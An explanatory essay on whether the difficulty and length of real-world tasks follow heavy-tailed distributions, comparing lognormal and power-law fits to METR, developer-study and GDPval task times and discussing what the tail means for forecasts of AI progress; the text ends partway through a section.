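# Is the difficulty of real-world tasks heavy-tailed, and what would that mean for AI forecasting?

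## What would it mean for task difficulty to be heavy-tailed?

A quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution when its very large values, though rare, are too big or too frequent to ignore. City size is an example. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, so the average is a poor guide to how big a city is. Human height is not heavy-tailed, and the average is a good guide to it, since the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. Task difficulty could resemble either, so a very hard task might be a few times harder than a typical one or many thousands of times harder.

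AI forecasts depend on whether task difficulty is heavy-tailed. The best-known measurements of AI progress use tasks that take a skilled person between a second and about thirty hours. If the hardest few per cent of real tasks would take far longer than that, progress on the measured tasks is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do everything.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compared two ways to forecast AI progress. A forecaster can extrapolate from what AI systems do now, or estimate how hard the remaining tasks are from evidence such as the computing power of the human brain and the supply of training data. Erdil granted that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks at which AI already has some competence. Extrapolation has a bad record for tasks that AI cannot do at all. For example, a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng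 left out both programming and mathematics, which were among the most prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil concluded that extrapolators underestimate future progress. If difficulty is heavy-tailed, they could instead overestimate it, because the last tasks could remain out of reach long after the typical ones have become routine. To support either conclusion, a forecaster needs some estimate of how hard it is to automate the tasks AI cannot yet do.

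### How people measure difficulty

Difficulty has no natural unit, so the answer depends a good deal on how one measures it. The most common measure is *task length*, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, paid professionals to attempt software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

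Task length isn't fully objective, because it depends on who does the task and what counts as one task. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Anyone can also make a long task by stringing short ones together. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, excludes such strings, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task, in METR's sense, is a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split among many people.

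Test theory measures difficulty without a clock. In item response theory, a standard statistical model of exams, each question has a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ, and the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how sharply success falls off as questions get harder. Statisticians estimate b from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting *item difficulty* ranks questions well, but its units are arbitrary, and a question with b = 4 is not "twice as hard" as one with b = 2 in any sense that matters outside the model.

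The *first-try success rate* is the probability that a given AI model solves a given problem in one attempt. The *cost of a solution* is the money or computing time needed to get a correct answer. When attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct answer, that cost is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the first-try success rate.

Kwa and colleagues defined the *time horizon* by adding task length to the exam model. For each AI system, they fitted the same S-shaped curve as above, but replaced b with the logarithm of task length and θ with the logarithm of a fitted number h. The curve predicts a 50% chance of success on a task of length h, so h is called the system's 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs. The exam model infers difficulty from test-takers' results, whereas Kwa and colleagues based it on how long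 humans take to do the tasks. They found that tasks of equal length vary widely in how difficult they are for models.

### Four kinds of tail

The *tail* of a distribution is the part beyond some high value, here the hardest tasks. The simplest way to describe it is the survival function S(T), the share of tasks longer than T.

| Tail | S(T), the share of tasks longer than T | Constants |
|---|---|---|
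| Exponential | e^(−T/τ) | τ: the mean length |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ) | μ, σ: mean and standard deviation of ln T; Φ: the cumulative normal curve |
| Power law (Pareto) | (T/m)^(−k), for T above m | m: where the power law begins; k: the tail index |
| Truncated power law | (T^(−k) − M^(−k)) / (m^(−k) − M^(−k)), and zero above M | M: the ceiling |

If a task has already taken T hours, the chance that it will take more than 2T in total depends on the tail of the distribution. With an exponential tail, the chance is e^(−T/τ), which soon becomes tiny as T grows. With a power law, it is 2^(−k) whatever T is, so a task that has taken ten hours has the same chance of doubling as one that has taken a thousand. Newman shows that the power law is the only distribution that is scale-free in this way. A lognormal falls in between. Its chance of doubling declines as T grows, but so slowly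 that its tail still decays more slowly than any exponential, which is the formal definition of a *heavy tail*. Far enough out, a lognormal tail is thinner than that of any power law.

A smaller tail index k means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when k is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when k is 1 or less. Any real sample still has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, the average varies widely from one sample to the next because an occasional enormous value swamps the rest. Many papers quote the exponent of the density, which is k + 1, instead of the exponent of the survival function, which is k.

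A truncated tail can bend downwards gradually instead of stopping abruptly. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard reference on fitting power laws, models such a tail as a power law multiplied by e^(−λx).

### What produces each shape

An exponential tail arises when the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, however long the work has gone on.

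Task times are approximately lognormal when they are the product of many independent factors. A bug might take twice as long to fix because the code has no documentation, three times as long because the tests are slow, and half as long because a colleague has seen something like it. These factors multiply, so the logarithm of the total time is a sum of their logarithms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) credits the connection to the economist Gibrat, who wrote of a "law of proportionate effect" around 1930.

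Exponential growth that stops at a random time produces a power law. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, start with the simplest case, a quantity that grows as e^(gt) and has a constant rate s of stopping. It ends up larger than x only if it is still growing at time (ln x)/g. The probability of that is e^(−s(ln x)/g) = x^(−s/g), a power law with tail index s/g. If the growth rate is 10% a week and the stopping rate is 20% a week, the index is 2. Slower stopping or faster growth makes the tail heavier. Work might behave like this. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers problems that only make sense to someone who has made the earlier fixes. If new problems arrive in proportion to the work already done, and the task ends at an unpredictable point, task lengths would follow a power law.

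Such stories are weak evidence for the shape of a distribution, because very small changes to them alter the result. Mitzenmacher gives the example of an income that doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at every step. Its distribution tends towards a lognormal, but adding a floor below which income cannot drop makes it converge to a power law with index 1. Mixing people who have been through different numbers of steps can also produce a power law. Mitzenmacher found that economists, biologists and computer scientists had repeated the same argument over which distribution fits, and doubted that a definitive answer was possible.

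A tail is truncated if it stops at some maximum task length. The maximum may be real, since no individual can work on a task for longer than a career, about 80,000 hours, and managers usually split work up long before that. It may also result from the study's design. If researchers stop every attempt after eight hours, their data will include no times above eight hours, however long the tasks would take.

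### The same ordinary tasks, two different tails

If the median task in a body of work takes 1 hour and the 90th percentile is 8 hours, an exponential distribution cannot match both numbers, because a median of 1 hour would put its 90th percentile at 3.3 hours. A lognormal can match both with μ = ln 1 = 0 and σ = ln 8 / 1.28 = 1.62, since the 90th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. A power law can also match both if S(T), the share of tasks longer than T hours, falls from 50% to 10% as T rises from 1 to 8. Its index is then ln 5 / ln 8 = 0.77, and S(T) = 0.5 × T^(−0.77) from one hour upwards.

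| Task length | Longer than this: lognormal | Longer than this: power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 0.00014%, or one in 700,000 | 0.14%, or one in 700 |

Below 8 hours the curves differ by at most about four percentage points, which is less than the sampling error in a survey of a hundred tasks. At a month they differ by a factor of twelve, and at a year by a factor of about a thousand. More data on ordinary tasks would eventually reveal the small gap in the middle, but a slightly different lognormal or power law could then close it, leaving the tail as uncertain as before. A survey of a hundred tasks also provides little direct evidence about the tail, since even if the power law is true, there is a 38% chance that none of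 them exceeds 167 hours.

The table can also be read in reverse, to find the task length an AI would have to reach to cover a given share of tasks. Suppose an AI could do every task up to some length and none beyond it. To cover 99% of tasks, it would have to reach 44 hours under the lognormal and about 160 hours under the power law. To cover 99.9%, it would have to reach 150 hours under the lognormal and about 3,000 under the power law. These lengths are also fair guesses at the longest task in a sample of a hundred and a sample of a thousand, respectively. Under the power law, the longest task in the larger sample would therefore be roughly twenty times as long, so someone who had studied only a hundred tasks would have little idea how long the longest of a thousand would be.

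### The scale decides whether a tail is heavy

Whether a quantity is heavy-tailed depends on the scale used to measure it. If T has a power-law tail with index k, then ln T has an exponential tail with rate k. Newman gives the converse as one way power laws arise, since e^X follows a power law if X is exponentially distributed. In the example, each time the length threshold doubles, 58% of the remaining tasks are still longer than it. This tail is heavy when length is measured in hours, but only exponential when it is measured in doublings. A lognormal has an even lighter tail on the logarithmic scale, where it becomes a normal distribution.

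Similarly, first-try success rates lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot have a heavy tail, but the average number of attempts a problem needs is the reciprocal of its success rate, which has no upper limit. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1% of problems need more than 100 attempts on average and 0.1% need more than 1,000, which is a power law with index 1. Newman derives the general result that the reciprocal of any quantity whose density does not vanish at zero has a tail of this form.

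*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the time horizon. If a task consists of n independent steps and the AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, it finishes the task half the time when (1 − ε)^n = 1/2, or n ≈ 0.69/ε. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the horizon from about 69 steps to about 690. As the error rate approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, although both describe the same improvement.

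Predicting dates from a tail index therefore also requires a rate of progress on the same scale. Getting from 8 hours to 3,000 takes between eight and nine doublings. If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, the heavy tail adds a few doublings to the wait. If the time horizon grew by eight hours a year instead, the same increase would take almost four centuries. A later section covers which of these the evidence supports and what follows for forecasts.

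### Counting tasks and counting hours

So far each task has counted once. This *count-weighted* distribution suits someone who wants to know what share of requests an AI can handle. An employer or an economist is more likely to care about the share of working time, which calls for an *hour-weighted* distribution, where a 100-hour task counts a hundred times as much as a 1-hour task. The hour-weighted distribution always has the heavier tail, and for a power law the difference can be calculated exactly.

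The derivation takes three lines. With count-weighted index k, the density of task lengths is proportional to T^(−k−1). Multiplying by T, to count hours, makes it proportional to T^(−k). Adding up the hours in all tasks longer than T and dividing by the total gives

share of hours in tasks longer than T = (T/m)^(−(k−1)).

The hour-weighted index is the count-weighted index minus one. With a count-weighted index of 2, tasks more than ten times the minimum length make up 1% of tasks and 10% of hours. Hours are far more concentrated with a count-weighted index of 1.1, where the longest 20% of tasks would take up 86% of working hours. Newman uses the same formula for personal wealth and finds that the richest 20% of people hold 86% of the total.

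The formula holds only if k is greater than 1. Otherwise the total number of hours, which the formula divides by, is infinite. The example's k of 0.77 fails this condition, so subtracting one to get an "index" of −0.23 would be meaningless. The distribution of hours then depends entirely on where the tail stops. If tasks are capped at 2,000 hours, those longer than a month take up about 50% of all working time. Raising the cap to 20,000 hours increases that share to about 72%, though it adds hardly any tasks.

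A lognormal has a finite mean. Weighting tasks by their hours gives another lognormal with the same σ and with μ increased by σ². In the example, this moves the median from 1 hour to 14. Half of all working time goes into tasks longer than 14 hours, which are 5% of the tasks, and 6% goes into tasks longer than a month. So even with the thinner of the two tails, most working time goes into tasks much longer than the median task.

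Published tail indices use both count-weighting and hour-weighting, and confusing the two shifts an index by one, which is more than most disputes about its value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fits an hour-weighted tail to METR's tasks and warns that its count-weighted figure from another set of work tasks is not directly comparable. How often a task comes up also matters. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) distinguishes how long a task takes each time from the share of a worker's time it takes up, and calculates the share by multiplying length by frequency. A professor may spend much of the week on emails, though each is short. A list that includes each job duty once is neither count-weighted nor hour-weighted, and one cannot estimate a tail from it without the frequencies.

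### Telling the shapes apart

The traditional way to look for a power law in a list of task lengths is to plot the share of tasks longer than T against T, with both axes logarithmic. Under a power law, that share is (T/m)^(−k), and its logarithm is a straight line in ln T with slope −k. But a straight plot is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can produce one too. Clauset and colleagues drew a hundred values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots were roughly straight. Mitzenmacher explains the lognormal case using the logarithm of its density, which is −ln T, minus a constant, minus (ln T − μ)²/2σ². When σ is large, the squared term stays small over several orders of magnitude, so the log density is close to a straight line in ln T.

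Fitting the line by least squares makes things worse. From 10,000 artificial values with a true tail index of 1.5, Clauset and colleagues got 0.39 by running a regression line through the histogram, and the standard error gave no warning. They recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the index that makes the observed data most probable. For the n tasks longer than a threshold m,

estimated k = n / (sum of ln(Tᵢ/m)),

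with a standard error of about k/√n. As a rule of thumb they want at least 50 values above the threshold.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the formula. If the threshold is too low, tasks that don't follow the power law distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few tasks are left. Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the largest vertical gap between the data and the fitted curve. In their trials, this method needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well.

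An older check is to raise the threshold and see whether the estimated index changes. With a true power law, it stays the same apart from noise. If we instead fit a power law to tasks that follow the lognormal with σ = 1.62, using everything above 1 hour, the estimate is 0.77, the same as the index of the rival power law. It rises to 1.3 with a threshold of 8 hours, 1.8 at 40 hours, and 2.3 at 167 hours. An index that keeps rising is a sign of a lognormal or a truncated tail, but few tasks are long enough to show this clearly. In a sample of 200, about 20 would exceed 8 hours and two or three would exceed 40 hours. The standard error on the 1.3 estimate would be 0.3, so the rise from 0.77 would be only suggestive.

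Fitting an index does not show that the data follow a power law. To test that, Clauset and colleagues simulate many data sets from the fitted curve and fit a new power law to each. They reject the power law if at most a tenth of the simulated sets are as far from their own fits as the real data are from theirs. With a hundred values or fewer, data from a lognormal or exponential distribution usually pass this test too. It is more useful to check whether another curve, such as a lognormal, fits better, which they do with a likelihood-ratio test. This divides the probability of the data under the best-fitting power law by their probability under the best-fitting lognormal. The power law fits better if the logarithm of this ratio is well above zero, and the lognormal fits better if it is well below. If the logarithm is close enough to zero that chance could explain the difference, the test does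 not show which curve fits better.

These tests are usually inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues ran them on 24 data sets that people had claimed follow power laws, including city populations, deaths in wars and citations of scientific papers. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test for 17 of them. But the tests ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, which the power law also fitted badly. Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the direct comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). For nearly a dozen sets, including forest fires and earthquakes, a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one.

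Clauset and colleagues argue that the choice between two curves that fit equally well matters as soon as a forecaster extrapolates. Curves that agree everywhere in the data can give enormously different frequencies for large earthquakes or meteor impacts. They advise looking for a mechanism that would favour one shape. For tasks, that means returning to the fragile explanations based on multiplying factors and random stopping.

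Task difficulty may also follow a mixture of a lognormal and a power law. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (Perline and Perline, 2015) studies the "words" that a monkey would produce by hitting typewriter keys at random, with a limit on word length. The probabilities of these words are close to lognormal in the middle and follow a power law at the top, but the whole distribution looks lognormal over nearly its entire range. A lognormal can therefore fit most tasks well even if the hardest ones follow a power law. Only long tasks can settle whether they do, and METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At 16 hours, the two curves in the example are still close, at 4.4% and 5.8%.

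## How long do real tasks take people?

Estimating a tail requires the lengths of individual tasks, which few data sets record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, brings together three that do. Tadepalli needed a tail index for a model of how quickly AI could take over AI research, and assumed from the start that the tail was a power law.

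### Three sets of task times

The main set comes from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 belong to HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and the other 66 are single actions that take less than a minute. The professionals METR paid to work on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had the same computing environment and instructions as the AI agents. Tadepalli left out the very short actions, which METR's own staff had timed under a different procedure, and every task that nobody had completed, leaving 96 tasks.

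The second set is real work from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 16 experienced programmers listed bugs to fix and features to add in projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI on each item, and the programmers later reported how long the work had taken. AI made the work 19% slower on average, but this effect was small compared with the differences in time between items, so Tadepalli pooled all 246 items, with and without AI.

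*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers far more kinds of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and reported how long each takes in real life, and several others in the same occupation checked the figures. Only summary statistics are public.

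| Hours | Tasks | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | 96 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Developer study | 246 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 2 | 4 | 8 | not published | 605 |

The longest GDPval task would take one person about fifteen working weeks, which is 150 times as long as the median GDPval task. In the developer study, the longest item is only eight times as long as the median.

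### An index weighted by hours

Tadepalli's model divides up working time, so it needs an hour-weighted index. The ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is one divided by the average of ln(T/m) over all tasks longer than the threshold m. Tadepalli weights each task in that average by its length:

hour-weighted index = (sum of Tᵢ) / (sum of Tᵢ ln(Tᵢ/m)).

Suppose three tasks exceed a four-hour threshold and take 5, 6 and 16 hours. The plain average of ln(T/4) is 0.67, which gives an index of 1.5. Weighting each task by its length gives the 16-hour task 16/27 of the total weight, which raises the average to 0.95 and lowers the index to 1.05. One or two long tasks can therefore largely determine the result.

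| Data | Threshold | Tasks above it | Count-weighted index | Hour-weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | 1 hour | 27 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| | 2 hours | 19 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| | 4 hours | 15 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| Developer study | 1 hour | 148 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| | 2 hours | 68 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| | 4 hours | 21 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| GDPval | 8 hours | 330 | 1.34 | not available |

Tadepalli prefers an index of 1.31, estimated from the METR tasks longer than four hours. The estimates range from 0.52, for METR tasks longer than one hour, to 1.87, for tasks in the developer study longer than four hours. If the index is 1.31, then 40% of the hours in tasks above any given length are in tasks more than twice that long. That share is 70% for an index of 0.52 and 27% for 1.87.

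The preferred value was estimated from only 15 tasks, which took between 4 and 18.5 hours. Clauset and colleagues recommended at least 50 values above the threshold. Their formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 for the count-weighted estimate of 1.74. The hour-weighted estimate is even less certain because it depends mostly on fewer tasks. Tadepalli also fitted a straight line to the logarithms and got 1.29, but this fit used the same 15 tasks, so the agreement is weak support for the preferred value.

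### Does a power law fit?

Tadepalli did not compare the power law with other distributions. The calculations below make a rough comparison using only the published indices and quartiles.

In the METR suite, the hour-weighted index more than doubles as the threshold rises from one hour to four, whereas it would stay steady under a pure power law. The count-weighted index also more than doubles, from 0.76 to 1.74. If its true value were 0.76, a sample of 15 tasks would give an estimate of 1.74 or higher less than 1% of the time. The METR tasks above one hour therefore do not follow a single power law. Those above four hours might, but there are only 15 of them, too few to tell.

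The gap between the two kinds of index also doesn't match a pure power law, for which it would be exactly 1. Above four hours, the gap is 0.43 in the METR suite and 0.26 in the developer study. A lognormal produces a gap smaller than 1, and so does a tail that has been cut off, because weighting by hours cannot restore long tasks that are missing from the sample. A small sample from a true power law would often lack those tasks too, so the small gaps are only weak evidence against a power law.

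Assuming that task lengths are lognormal gives more specific predictions. The quartiles of log task length then lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the median, so σ is the natural log of the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower, divided by 1.35. The median and σ determine the whole distribution. A reasonable estimate for the longest of n tasks is the length that one task in n would exceed.

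| Data | σ | 90th percentile, lognormal | 90th percentile, data | Longest, lognormal | Longest, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | 1.9 | 4.6 hours | 5.5 hours | 32 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Developer study | 0.85 | 3.6 hours | 3.8 hours | 11 hours | 10 hours |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | 1.06 | – | – | 80 hours | 100 hours |
| GDPval, all 1,320 tasks | 1.03 | – | – | about 100 hours | 605 hours |

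The lognormal fits the developer study very well. It predicts that the count-weighted index rises with the threshold from 1.34 to 1.92 to 2.61. The measured values are 1.33, 1.72 and 2.13, all within about one standard error of the predictions. A power law with the index of 1.33 measured at the one-hour threshold would have put the longest item at about 43 hours instead of 10.

For the METR suite, the lognormal predicts indices of 0.81, 0.95 and 1.09 at the three thresholds. The first two are close to the measured values, but the measured index at the third threshold, four hours, is 1.74. Tasks of 4 to 8 hours are more common than the lognormal predicts, and much longer tasks are missing. This could happen if something stopped the longest attempts, but with so few tasks it could also be chance. The comparison also depends on rounding. The published lower quartile of 0.1 hours could be anything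 from 0.05 to 0.15, so the longest task predicted by the lognormal could be anywhere from 16 to about 106 hours.

GDPval has too many long tasks for a lognormal distribution. One of its 1,320 tasks is reported to take 605 hours, but if a lognormal fitted to the quartiles were right, the chance of any task taking that long would be about one in 1,500. A single misreported time could explain this, but the standard deviation suggests there are other very long tasks. The lognormal implies a standard deviation of about 9 hours, while the published figure is 24.7. Without the 605-hour task, the published figure would still be about 18. A power law with index 1.34 above eight hours, cut off at 605, implies a standard deviation of about 22 hours.

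The mean of all 1,320 tasks, 8.63 hours, supports the same conclusion. Given that mean and the quartiles, the longest quarter of tasks must average between 20 and 28 hours. The lognormal predicts an average of 17 hours for that quarter, and the truncated power law predicts 24. The lognormal fits the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public much better, and the longest of those takes 100 hours. The excess of very long tasks appears only in the larger sample.

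That excess might come from pooling 44 occupations rather than from a power law within any of them. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) warns that pooling dissimilar projects may create a heavy tail in data on project delays. Rescaling the projects to make them comparable raised the tail exponent from 1.5 to 2.5. Nobody can make a similar correction for GDPval without times for the individual tasks. For a forecast about work in general, though, the pooled tail is the relevant one, whatever its cause.

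### GDPval's index is much lower than it looks

GDPval's index of 1.34 can't be compared directly with the METR suite's 1.31, because GDPval's is weighted by tasks and METR's by hours. Subtracting one converts GDPval's to an hour-weighted index of about 0.34, which implies a much heavier tail than the preferred value and lies below the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

The difference is large in practice. With an hour-weighted index of 1.31, tasks longer than a 40-hour week account for 12% of all the hours spent on tasks longer than an eight-hour working day. With an index of 0.34 and a ceiling of 605 hours, they account for about 45%.

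The hour-weighted index of 0.34 is uncertain because the fit uses only the 75th percentile and the single longest task. If that task had taken half as long, the hour-weighted index would be 0.60 and the count-weighted index 1.60. Even without a fitted curve, GDPval's quartiles and mean show that the longest quarter of its tasks accounts for between 59% and 82% of all the hours. The 605-hour task alone accounts for 5%.

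### What METR's timing leaves out

METR and its contributors wrote the METR tasks rather than drawing them at random from people's work, and METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. When METR expanded the suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 because it needed harder tests for stronger models. A tail index for such a suite partly measures how many long tasks METR chose to include.

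Most of the long tasks are also missing from Tadepalli's fit. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31, fewer than the 6 it had in the smaller suite, and relies on estimates for the rest. Tadepalli reasonably excluded the tasks with estimated times. Among HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, this reduced the share that take eight hours or more from 19% in the suite to 5% in the fit.

Even the measured times are too short for the hardest tasks. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours on a task, and RE-Bench also had an eight-hour limit. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a critique by someone who wrote a task for HCAST, compares a hypothetical task that takes 1 to 10 hours with another that takes 1 to 100, where every value in each range is equally likely. If attempts stop at eight hours and only successes count, both tasks get a measured length of about four hours. But 78% of attempts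 at the first would succeed and only 7% of attempts at the second, so the second might well have no successful attempts and be missing from the data.

Statisticians call such data *censored*, meaning that for the hardest cases only a lower limit on the true value is known. The usual remedy is to keep the unfinished attempts in the analysis as "longer than eight hours". Leaving them out makes the tail look thinner. It also limits the values the estimator can produce, because the weighted average of ln(T/m) cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the longest task to the threshold. With a longest task of 18.5 hours and a threshold of four hours, the hour-weighted index cannot be below 0.65, however heavy the real tail is. The corresponding minimum for the developer study is 1.09, so neither fit could have produced GDPval's 0.34.

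METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than everyone else, which also shortened the times. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged contractors to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Fewer than half of the attempts at the longest tasks succeeded. Giving up probably thins the tail of the distribution, because it affects hard tasks most. Tadepalli argues that the incentives shift the whole distribution towards shorter times without a clear effect on its slope. That would be right if they shortened every task by the same factor, because rescaling a power law doesn't change its slope.

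There is also a bias in the other direction. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who knew the project, since its contractors started with little context. This affects short tasks most. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's code, a maintainer fixed one problem in 5 minutes and another in 20. Contractors took 81 and 113 minutes, and the second fix still needed changes. The ratio between the two times fell from 4 to 1.4 because the contractors spent a long time on each problem getting to know the code. Similarly, on the timed tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead narrows the measured gap between short and long tasks, which lowers the σ of any lognormal fitted to the quartiles.

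### Can estimates fill the gap?

Including METR's estimates for the untimed tasks would bring the long tasks back, but the estimates are of doubtful quality. No one completed the HCAST contributor's task in a timed attempt, so METR relied mainly on the hours a tester reported. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor nevertheless found that removing all the estimated tasks hardly changed METR's trend in time horizons, perhaps because the AI systems of early 2025 failed nearly all of them. A tail index would still be sensitive to these estimates, because it depends on the longest tasks.

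The programmers in the developer study forecast how long each item would take before starting it, and Tadepalli tabulates the forecasts and the actual times. The longest forecast was 6 hours and the longest actual time was 10. Items longer than 4 hours accounted for 9% of the forecast hours but 32% of the actual hours. Forecasts were slightly too long for the typical item and much too short in the tail, so a tail index based on them would have been too high.

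A much larger record of software work shows that estimates can also err the other way. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) covers 61,817 tasks for which teams logged planned and actual minutes. The fitted relation is

actual minutes = 1.5 × (planned minutes)^0.85.

By this formula, a task planned at one hour typically took 49 minutes, and one planned at ten hours took a little under six hours. Treating planned lengths as actual ones would therefore overstate how long the largest planned tasks usually take. The actual times could still have a heavy tail, because the formula gives only the typical time for each planned length, not how widely tasks vary around it. Some tasks planned at one hour may have taken ten.

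### The developer study and GDPval were selective too

Becker and colleagues asked the programmers to choose items of at most two hours and to split longer ones into parts. A ten-hour job might therefore appear as five two-hour jobs, which removes a task from the tail and adds several to the middle. The programmers did not always comply, and a quarter of their forecasts were for 2.5 hours or more. Still, although a lognormal fits the study's data well, this is weak evidence about software work as a whole, because the study excluded most of the long tasks that would distinguish a lognormal from a power law.

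A larger follow-up did not fix the problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers kept work out of that study because they expected AI to speed it up and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Many also had AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long each task took. For similar reasons, Tadepalli did not use the follow-up.

GDPval had no time limit, so it is the only one of the three sets in which a task of several weeks could appear. But its times are experts' recollections, which Patwardhan and colleagues accept may be too high or too low. They also report two different averages for the 220 public tasks, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and 9.49 hours. The choice of tasks could bias the tail either way. OpenAI wanted long tasks and advertises their length as an advantage of the benchmark, which might have led experts to submit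 unusually large pieces of work. But the benchmark excludes work that requires communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, and long projects probably require these more often than short ones do.

### Wider samples of work

Other data sets cover much more work, but none measures the tail well. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and asked experienced workers how long specific examples take. The answers for 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks range from under a minute to over a week, and most are between 1 and 10 hours. These times are similar to those in GDPval and well above the METR suite's median of 24 minutes. The researchers did not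 fit a distribution to the tail, and their sample includes each O*NET task at most twice, regardless of how often people do it.

*Estimating time spent on work tasks* weighted tasks by the time workers spend on them, which changed 11 of the 25 occupations on researchers' list of those most exposed to AI and moved the top of the list from clerical towards analytical work. Previous weights came from coarse O*NET ratings or from language models' guesses. The new weights are still shares of working time, so they can't show how heavy the tail of task lengths is.

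Records of AI use count a task each time it occurs. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's model Claude to estimate how long a professional would need to do the work in 100,000 conversations. The average was 1.4 hours. Management tasks averaged 2 hours and food preparation tasks about half an hour. Very long tasks are probably under-represented, because the sample includes only tasks that people thought worth bringing to a chatbot. Anthropic also summarised each type of task by its median, which rare long cases barely affect.

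Claude's estimates also vary too little. Anthropic checked them against 1,000 software tasks with tracked times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and Anthropic concluded that the real differences in length may be larger than the estimated ones. A tail index calculated from such estimates would be too high, making the tail look thinner than it is.

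Company records avoid guesswork but often measure elapsed time rather than time spent working. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) analyses one company's task records, in which people started and finished 51% of tasks on the same day. The rest have a very long tail of elapsed working days. The number of tasks falls roughly as a power law in the days between two stages of the work, with an exponent of 1 for one pair of stages and 1.2 for another. These are exponents of the density, so the tail indices are only about 0 and 0.2. The curve with exponent 1 cannot continue indefinitely, because it would imply infinitely many tasks. More importantly, some tasks that needed little effort remained open for many days. Elapsed time includes waiting for other people and other work, so its heavy tail is weak evidence of how much work the hardest tasks need.

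### Direct comparisons of the curves

Kwa and colleagues observed that when several people complete the same task, their times are roughly lognormal. This describes variation between people, and the lengths of different tasks could still follow another distribution. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* reports that the durations of activities in project schedules follow a power law, while the delays to those activities are lognormal.

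The most thorough comparison found that neither shape fits best. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) used the methods of Clauset and colleagues on the time that open-source projects take to process bugs. It compared a power law, a power law with an exponential cut-off, a lognormal, an exponential and a stretched exponential, whose survival function is

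S(T) = e^(−(T/τ)^β).

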